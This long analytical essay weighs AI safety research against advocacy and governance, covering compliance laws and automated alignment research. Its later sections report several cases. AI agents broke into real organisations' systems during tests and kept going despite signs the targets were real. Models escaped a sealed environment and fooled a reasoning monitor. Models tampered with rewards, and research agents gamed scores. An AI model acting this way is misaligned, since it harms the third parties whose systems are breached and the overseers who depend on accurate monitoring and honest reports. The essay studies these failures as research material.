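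Wentworth doesn't estimate how many people have followed Alice's path, and he admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking. One reviewer on LessWrong thought the essay did more harm than good. The reviewer said that it was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and that it is often correct to choose problems you can make progress on. The reviewer also suspected that Wentworth, who favours the methods of physics, mainly disliked other people's taste in research. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful but thought that people could do great work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve one big problem.

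### Casper and Byrnes on institutions

In 2025 Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, argued that the field should treat AI safety as a permanent problem for institutions. Alignment makes a system do what its operators want, so it's enough for safety only if the operators are reliably responsible and no disaster arises from interactions among many systems and institutions. He compares this to nuclear technology, where power plants and bombs now almost always do what their users intend but the danger of nuclear war remains.

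Casper also thinks AI companies benefit when people regard safety as a technical problem, because the companies would then build and sell the solution. Progress on alignment could even increase some risks, by speeding up AI development or making models more useful to people who want to cause harm. He wants the community to make government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters its core priorities.

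Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment, replied that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and competition between companies. He objected to the suggestion that people should work on institutions instead of alignment, because it treated one's gain as the other's loss. He compared the situation to biology, where some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, and argued that this doesn't mean the inventors of the strictest containment methods wasted their time. In his view, some people should make those methods cheaper and easier to use, while others press laboratories to adopt them and others argue against doing the riskiest experiments at all.

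Byrnes's argument is convincing about goals but less so about budgets. Two kinds of work can both be necessary and still compete for money. A foundation with $1 million to give must divide it between research and advocacy, even if it believes that each would fail without the other.

Casper and Byrnes disagreed mostly about a technical question, whether we are already good enough at alignment. Casper thought it "more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good" at it. Byrnes called this a coherent but separate position, and said Casper should have written one essay arguing that alignment is easy and another arguing that institutions are weak. He would have agreed with the second. In late 2026, AISI wrote to the British prime minister with doubts about current safety techniques. The letter supports Byrnes more than Casper, though it doesn't prove that those techniques will fail.

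Another participant in the discussion did technical work because they were best at it, but donated almost entirely to governance. People like this choose their work by skill and their donations by what they think is scarce, so anyone counting only jobs would record them as supporting only technical research.

### Advocates and policy researchers

Some of the argument has been about the balance between research and advocacy within governance. In a 2025 series of posts, the head of a small American advocacy organisation estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time staff in AI governance research and only 55.75 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought this was backwards. He argued that a crew of 1,000 builders can use a full-time surveyor, but two friends building houses should both pick up a hammer. In his view, policy papers do little good unless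 enough people present their ideas to legislators.

The author had an interest in this conclusion because, he said, most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his organisation. He left its ten staff out of the count, and including them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He worked from public websites and job titles and did not publish his list. His categories also differ from those in McAleese's headcount, since he describes Apollo Research staff as governance researchers.

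Readers sometimes mistakenly apply the series to technical research. When a commenter defended alignment work, the author replied that he had "no complaints at all" about it. He expected companies to adopt most good technical ideas without pressure. He wanted the additional advocates to come from governance research, so technical research would have lost nothing if funders had followed his advice exactly.

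In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank argued more broadly that political will was the scarcest input. He disclosed that his organisation does the kind of advocacy he recommends, and said his essay did not argue for stopping research. His first evidence was that companies don't use what researchers already know. In one set of safety ratings, the best company scored 35 percent, while a company that adopted every best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent. Regulation could close that gap without any new science. But that company would still be 41 points short of 100, and some of those points may depend on research.

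He also relied on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt put the risk of AI systems taking control at about 45 percent in a world like today's and about 7 percent under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to about 19 percent, which lowers the estimated reduction in risk from 84 percent to 58 percent. Either reduction would be large, but the estimates are personal judgements about what political will would achieve if it existed. They don't measure how much political will one more advocate could create.

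The essay's evidence on that question is less encouraging than its conclusion. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods of persuasion known, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders should stop treating a second or third advocacy group as redundant.

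The author partly accepts the objection that events persuade politicians better than advocates do. He thinks Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, may have done more to make officials aware of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. But the officials he met rarely drew conclusions about losing control of AI, and he thinks someone has to prepare them before the next event. His best tool for this is a technical paper reporting an experiment in which models behaved harmfully in simulated workplaces. He uses it in every presentation to policymakers and wants more research like it, so his advocacy creates some demand for technical work.

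### Whether research alone can increase risk

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, also from 2026, goes further. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Its argument has four premises:

- A company with more capable AI improves it faster.
- Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
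- Without strong policy, cautious companies adopt more of the safety measures that researchers propose.

If all four are true, each new safety measure slows the cautious companies but not the reckless ones. The reckless companies pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve even faster. The essay therefore ranks strong research with weak policy below weak research with weak policy. It ranks strong research with strong policy highest, since strong policy forces every company to adopt the same measures.

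The essay calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. Safety research can make protection require fewer resources, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, so that protection slows cautious companies less. But Anthropic did slow itself, as the premise predicts, when it postponed training its next model.

The fourth premise is plausible, but research can help even if companies adopt safety measures unevenly. A reckless company that adopts even a few cheap measures may be safer than it would have been without the research. The essay concedes this possibility, and also that customers might prefer safer suppliers. The argument is best understood as a reason to use regulation to bring research-based safety measures into general use. It gives little reason to do less research, and the outcome it favors depends on having plenty.

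### How much time politics would have to buy

The clearest way to compare research with political work is to ask how much more time the political work could give researchers. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez (2022) proposed that many alignment researchers switch to "buying time", meaning delaying dangerous AI. They estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were working directly on the problem and wanted to reduce this to about 50 percent. Much of the work they counted as buying time was technical, including evaluations and experiments to convince AI companies of the danger.

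*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), which Akash Wasil posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued mainly that a researcher who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every other researcher an extra year to work, while one who stays in the laboratory adds only her own work. A commenter named Emrik turned this into a rule for when switching breaks even. An average member of a field of 300 does about 0.3 percent of its work, so she would need to delay dangerous AI by 0.3 percent of the time she spends trying to delay it, or a little over a day per year.

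The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose 500 equally good researchers have five years before dangerous AI arrives. Together they can do 2,500 researcher-years of work. If 100 of them move to policy, the remaining 400 need 2,500 ÷ 400 = 6.25 years to do as much, so the policy work must buy at least 1.25 years, or 15 months. In general,

extra time needed = original time × people who leave ÷ people who stay.

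Fifteen months divided among 100 people is only about four and a half days each, but the time each person must gain rises as more people leave. If 250 moved to policy, the other 250 would need ten years, and each person who moved would have to gain more than seven days. The fifteen months is also an average over success and failure, so a campaign with one chance in ten of succeeding would have to gain twelve and a half years when it succeeded.

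Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption, with 100 of 500 researchers leaving | Extra time needed |
|---|---|
| All researchers are equal, and output is proportional to their number | 15 months |
| Output grows with the square root of the number of researchers | 7 months |
| The best 50 do ten times as much as the others, and none of them leaves | 7 months |
| The best 50 do ten times as much as the others, and all of them leave | Almost 7 years |
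| AI assistants make everyone five times as productive, but only during the extra time | 3 months |
| The same assistants arrive at the start of the fifth year | 5 to 6 months |

The second row represents diminishing returns. When many people work on the same few ideas, some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results, so losing a fifth of them reduces output by less than a fifth. With a square-root relationship, 400 people produce about 89 percent as much as 500 and need about 5.6 years to produce what 500 produce in five. Extra time has a further advantage over extra people if some steps must follow one another, because even a larger team can't do the second experiment until it has seen the result of the first.

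The effect of researchers leaving depends most on how unequal their skills are. If 50 people each do ten units of work a year and 450 each do one, the field produces 950 units a year. If 100 of the less productive researchers leave, it still produces 850. If the best 50 leave with 50 others, it produces only 400 and needs almost 12 years to do what the full field would have done in five. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted the most promising researchers to stay. They thought the best might be worth more than 50 or 100 typical ones, which would make both results more extreme.

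However, governments may not listen to the researchers a laboratory can most easily spare. MIRI described public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, as pivotal in changing opinion. Jan Kulveit, replying to the essay, also doubted that people who could be persuaded by a forum post to switch to political work would be good at the harder kinds. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one.

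Others doubted that political work would slow AI development at all. A commenter named Linch compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. He argued that companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, but that a delay would go against the interests of those 30,000 people. Oliver Habryka thought that telling people how powerful AI would become often made them want to help build it. If he is right, some campaigns leave less time for safety research, and researchers who join them also have less time to do it. For comparison, Anthropic's delay in late 2026 lasted about two months and applied to one company.

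The table also assumes that everyone who works on policy would otherwise have done research. A campaign that hires lobbyists, lawyers and former officials takes no researchers from the laboratories, so any delay it achieves is a gain. If the campaign also persuades companies to move their own engineers into safety work, research can grow even without a delay. Researchers should leave research only for political work that needs their expertise, and there may not be enough of that work for 100 people.

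AI systems that do research make later research time more valuable than earlier research time. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten ordinary years. At five times the usual productivity, 400 people do 2,000 researcher-years of work in a year, so in three months they can replace the 500 researcher-years that the people who left would have done. If the assistants arrive before the original deadline, the people who left would have had them too, so replacing their work takes longer, as the last row of the table shows. The assistants also have to be good at safety research in particular, which OpenAI's matched tests of GPT-6 Astra give some reason to doubt.

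Human research before then still matters. Nesov points out in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand unfinished research programmes to AI researchers when these become available. An incomplete idea from a human researcher might then direct years of automated work, and losing it would do far more harm than the three-month figure suggests.

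## 2025 to December 2026: safety paperwork becomes a legal duty, and AI agents cause real incidents

The senior researchers who could best direct automated research are also the people a company needs when it has to explain a model's risks to outsiders. Until 2025, companies mostly decided how much to explain. By the end of 2026, EU and California law required them to explain a good deal, and New York's law was about to do the same. In the same period, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, broke into real organisations' systems while companies were testing the agents.

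### What developers must now write and report

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter covers models with systemic risk, and signatories must produce two main documents under it. A company uses a Safety and Security Framework to explain how it assesses risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It uses a Model Report to tell the Commission's AI Office how it tested a particular model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have to assess every model with systemic risk for four kinds of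 risk, including loss of control. This duty creates some demand for evidence about alignment, although a company can try to meet it with the tests it already has.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can be fined up to $1 million each. The law does not require an outside audit.

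New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Large developers have to take Illinois's SB 315 into account as well.

If a developer released six models in a year, California would require six transparency reports, four summaries and a framework review, and the EU might require six Model Reports. These documents would describe many of the same tests. Anthropic (2026) noted "considerable overlap" between the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it follows, and the new laws borrow heavily from such frameworks. A researcher has to run and interpret a test once, but lawyers and editors can do much of the work of adapting the results for a second government. Each additional law therefore probably increases total compliance hours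 by more than it reduces research hours.

Official cost estimates are of limited use for measuring how much effort compliance draws away from safety research. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. But the estimate concerned products such as recruitment software, and the Commission made it before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models. It also did not separate safety researchers' time from that of lawyers and managers.

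Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Anthropic's own policy requires these reports, but much of their content could also be used in legal filings.

The same document contains an important admission, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. The gap had ended before Anthropic published the report, so writing it probably didn't prompt the repair. But outsiders learned from the report that a safeguard the company relied on had been missing in one setting.

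### What an outside review would cost

A regulator that receives a report still has to decide whether to believe it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one remedy, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own framework. The reviews it discusses are voluntary, but a legally required audit would take up staff time in much the same ways.

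Homewood and colleagues note that a review diverts employees' and managers' time. Senior managers negotiate the terms, staff give interviews, and lawyers supervise the reviewer's access to confidential documents. Some of this work stays the same however narrow the review is, so it is a greater burden for small companies. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and involving its lawyers early.

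The choice of reviewer also affects how much of the effort is drawn from safety research. In the simplest review that Homewood and colleagues suggest, one of the four largest accounting firms examines public documents and organisation charts. A more ambitious review adds staff interviews and an evaluation firm such as METR. An accountant would not otherwise have studied a model's goals, but some of METR's staff might have. The simplest review therefore takes the least research time, but its reviewers are also the least likely to notice that a technical claim is wrong.

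Even a thorough compliance review does not establish whether the framework's promises were good enough. Homewood and colleagues still think such reviews will help, partly because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from their managers.

### What practitioners think the work is worth

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how software developers judge the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They worked with a start-up that makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk under the Act, so it did not have to meet most of the requirements, but its managers wanted to prepare.

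The researchers condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight employees discussed them in a 90-minute workshop and placed each one on a chart of effort and impact:

| Requirements | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, data governance, risk management | High | Low |
| Performance evaluation, including logging and robustness | High | High |
| Transparency, human oversight and monitoring | Mostly low | High |

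Participants valued requirements that helped users or their own work. The law's logging requirement, for example, matched a tool they already wanted for tracing errors that customers reported. They saw little benefit in technical documentation beyond compliance. They thought formal risk management served auditors, since they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

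This is direct evidence that governance work competes for time, but here it competed with product development. None of the participants would otherwise have been studying how to align advanced models, so the workshop probably drew almost no effort away from technical safety research. It took 12 working hours in total across all participants, and the company's leaders thought they could spare 90 minutes at most.

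The ratings also measure usefulness to developers, but rules are meant to protect other people too. A record that seems useless to an engineer may help an inspector find a fault the company has missed. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs this kind of evidence, but they worry that developers who see no purpose in a document are more likely to treat it as a box to tick.

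The study covers one workshop at one company, which already held two management certificates and was unusually willing to prepare. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so participants were rating his area of work in front of him. The researchers tracked the company's actions for only eight weeks. Ratings could be quite different at a company that trains frontier models, especially for risk management, because engineers' informal checks are less likely to reveal a catastrophic risk than a bug.

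Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, a broad category that includes fairness, privacy and safety. In more than 120 of the studies, they found that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and evaluations cut short to meet product deadlines. Some said that lack of time had turned documentation into a compliance exercise.

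That suggests empty paperwork may instead result from a lack of time. A team with two weeks to examine a model may fill in the required form and skip the deeper analysis, even if the form takes only an afternoon. Abolishing the form would free up that afternoon, but the team would still need weeks more for the analysis.

Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners used existing and expected regulation to persuade managers to invest in responsible AI. When that works, a rule brings in people and money that would otherwise have gone to products. However, most of the evidence comes from interviews, and the review does not measure how much additional research resulted. It covers studies up to August 2025 and deals mainly with ordinary AI products, so it is better evidence of how companies respond to rules than of how rules affect research on verifying a model's goals.

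### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Rules can also reduce safety effort without creating paperwork. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model of two companies. One company, the generalist, builds a base model and raises its safety from zero to some level. The other, the specialist, then adapts the base model for a particular use and can raise its safety further. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

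In a simple case, revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the additional revenue. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 ÷ 2 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

A rule requiring the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.4 would reduce the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the generalist could then add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The generalist would earn half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than before. The specialist would earn only 0.2 − 0.4² = 0.04, but that is still better than leaving the market.

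| Minimum safety required | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist: 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Generalist: 0.5, specialist: 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone has the same kind of effect. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety below its original level. The last row shows that suitable requirements for both companies can double safety and leave both better off. Each company would like the other to invest more but cannot rely on a promise to do so, and a legal requirement makes that promise credible.

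Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies share the revenue, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will backfire. They find similar effects in simulations where companies also invest in performance. The result is theoretical and assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce an exact minimum, which nobody can do for alignment. A real generalist may also have reasons to invest that the model leaves out, such as fear of a scandal.

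The model still gives critics of badly placed rules a better argument than paperwork does, because in it a company cuts its safety work when the law makes someone else responsible. The EU Code and SB 53 avoid the simplest version of this mistake by putting duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The danger of such cuts would be greater if legislators removed those duties and regulated only the businesses that adapt the models.

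### AI agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth, from January. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

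Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions two other cases. In a test by Britain's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. OpenAI had disclosed that its models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment.

Better configuration would have helped more in some cases than in others. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI had opened the connection deliberately, so checking that it was closed would not have helped. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Stronger isolation and live monitoring might have stopped them, but the failure was more than a configuration error.

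Anthropic's explanation of its incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By the end of August it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

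The researchers tested this by restarting the models from points in the original record with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but not the Mythos 5 one.

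In a simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models' output correctly stated that the scenario was a simulation.

The incidents support the critics' view that important technical problems remain open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Fixing this requires ways to check a model's goals that don't depend on the model's own account, which a better reporting form would not provide.

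But they also support the case for better procedure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had begun reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its first search missed some records, which staff found in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. Those records revealed the fourth incident, about seven months after it happened.

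The two kinds of cause are also not completely separate. Anthropic thinks that some misbehaviour begins with defects in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, or cannot finish the task any other way, it may learn to cheat in general. To test this, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much.

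Part of the alignment problem therefore comes from ordinary failures of quality control. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More careful checking would have removed some of these defects without any scientific advance, but researchers still needed an experiment to show how much harm the defects could do.

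The new reporting laws may not cover such incidents well. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or other catastrophic harm, although it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that happens during a test and injures nobody may not qualify, so companies that disclosed these incidents may have gone beyond what California required.

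### What moved staff and paused training

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape. It asked its testing partners to verify that environments were closed, state clearly which targets were allowed, and monitor tests as they ran.

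Much of this was compliance work in the broad sense, because it consisted of checks, rules and agreements with partners. Unlike writing a report, it changed how the company ran its tests, and it probably set back model development more than safety research. But the pause in testing also held up some safety work, because evaluators could not examine unreleased models.

The best-known transfer of staff was Anthropic's move of 150 product engineers. Anthropic dates it to a company-wide security effort that began in early April, well before it discovered the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as part of the response to them. Anthropic was worried that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's use of agents had outgrown its defences. The move was temporary and also covered reliability and privacy. Product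 teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security.

Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers had therefore probably gone back to products before Anthropic transferred more people in November, so adding the two groups together overstates how many people were working on safety at the same time.

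Anthropic says that the April effort took precedence over other work, "including research", where necessary, but doesn't specify which research. If alignment researchers were among those who stopped, security would have crowded out technical safety research, though because of the risk of theft and misuse rather than a law or a reporting duty. The researchers who left model training moved the other way, from making models more capable to making them safer.

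Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild and check them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. The people who had built the environments spent the freeze testing and repairing them. This work was compliance with an internal rule, but it also directly improves how models behave, so it would be wrong to count those hours as research lost to compliance.

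### Automated alignment researchers

These transfers matter less if AI systems can do the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence).

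Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for cheating, and then the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the results and build on them.

The main score was how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. If a model scored 60 out of 100 before training and 90 afterwards, the method had closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75 percent. The researchers combined several benchmarks so that a method scored zero if results on even one of them failed to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general ability.

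The best methods improved results on all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent.

That comparison favors the agents because it sets the best of roughly 150 automated attempts against the average human attempt. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception was only about 20 percent. The 28 human researchers also had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They think people could choose what to measure, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

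An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing needed to train the models, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $128, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results.

Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 also did well on a much larger model, an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours they closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released version had closed 72 percent. But this covered only the ten chosen failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive further training. Some agents also cheated, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers found and excluded such behaviour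 in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4 percent).

If these results hold up, researchers' time is becoming less of a constraint on problems with good benchmarks. A company that moves someone from reducing sycophancy to writing a report can replace much of the lost work cheaply. Governance might still take the same share of researchers' hours, but each lost hour would matter less.

Chen and colleagues deliberately left out the tasks that critics care about most, those whose results people struggle to judge, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating such tasks could be dangerous even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Later experiments often expose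 such mistakes in other fields, but in alignment a company might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned model 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in only one case out of 1,000. If all three fail for the same reason, for instance because the model recognises tests, they will all miss it in 100 cases out of 1,000. Agents with the same training may design tests with the same weakness, and more reports would then increase confidence without improving safety.

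Someone has to judge whether the tests are independent and what they show about a model in real use. Few people can do this well, and companies need the same people for risk reports and outside reviews. Automated research could make their time more valuable by producing many more results for them to assess. Compliance work that took a few hours from them might harm safety research more than work that took many hours from researchers whom agents could replace.

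OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases would increase demand for this kind of judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. To write a sound one, a company's best researchers would have to work out which claims their tests support and where evidence is missing. Companies would have a strong reason to pay for the missing research if regulators rejected cases with large gaps. If regulators accepted such cases, the same researchers would spend their time defending conclusions that nobody could check.
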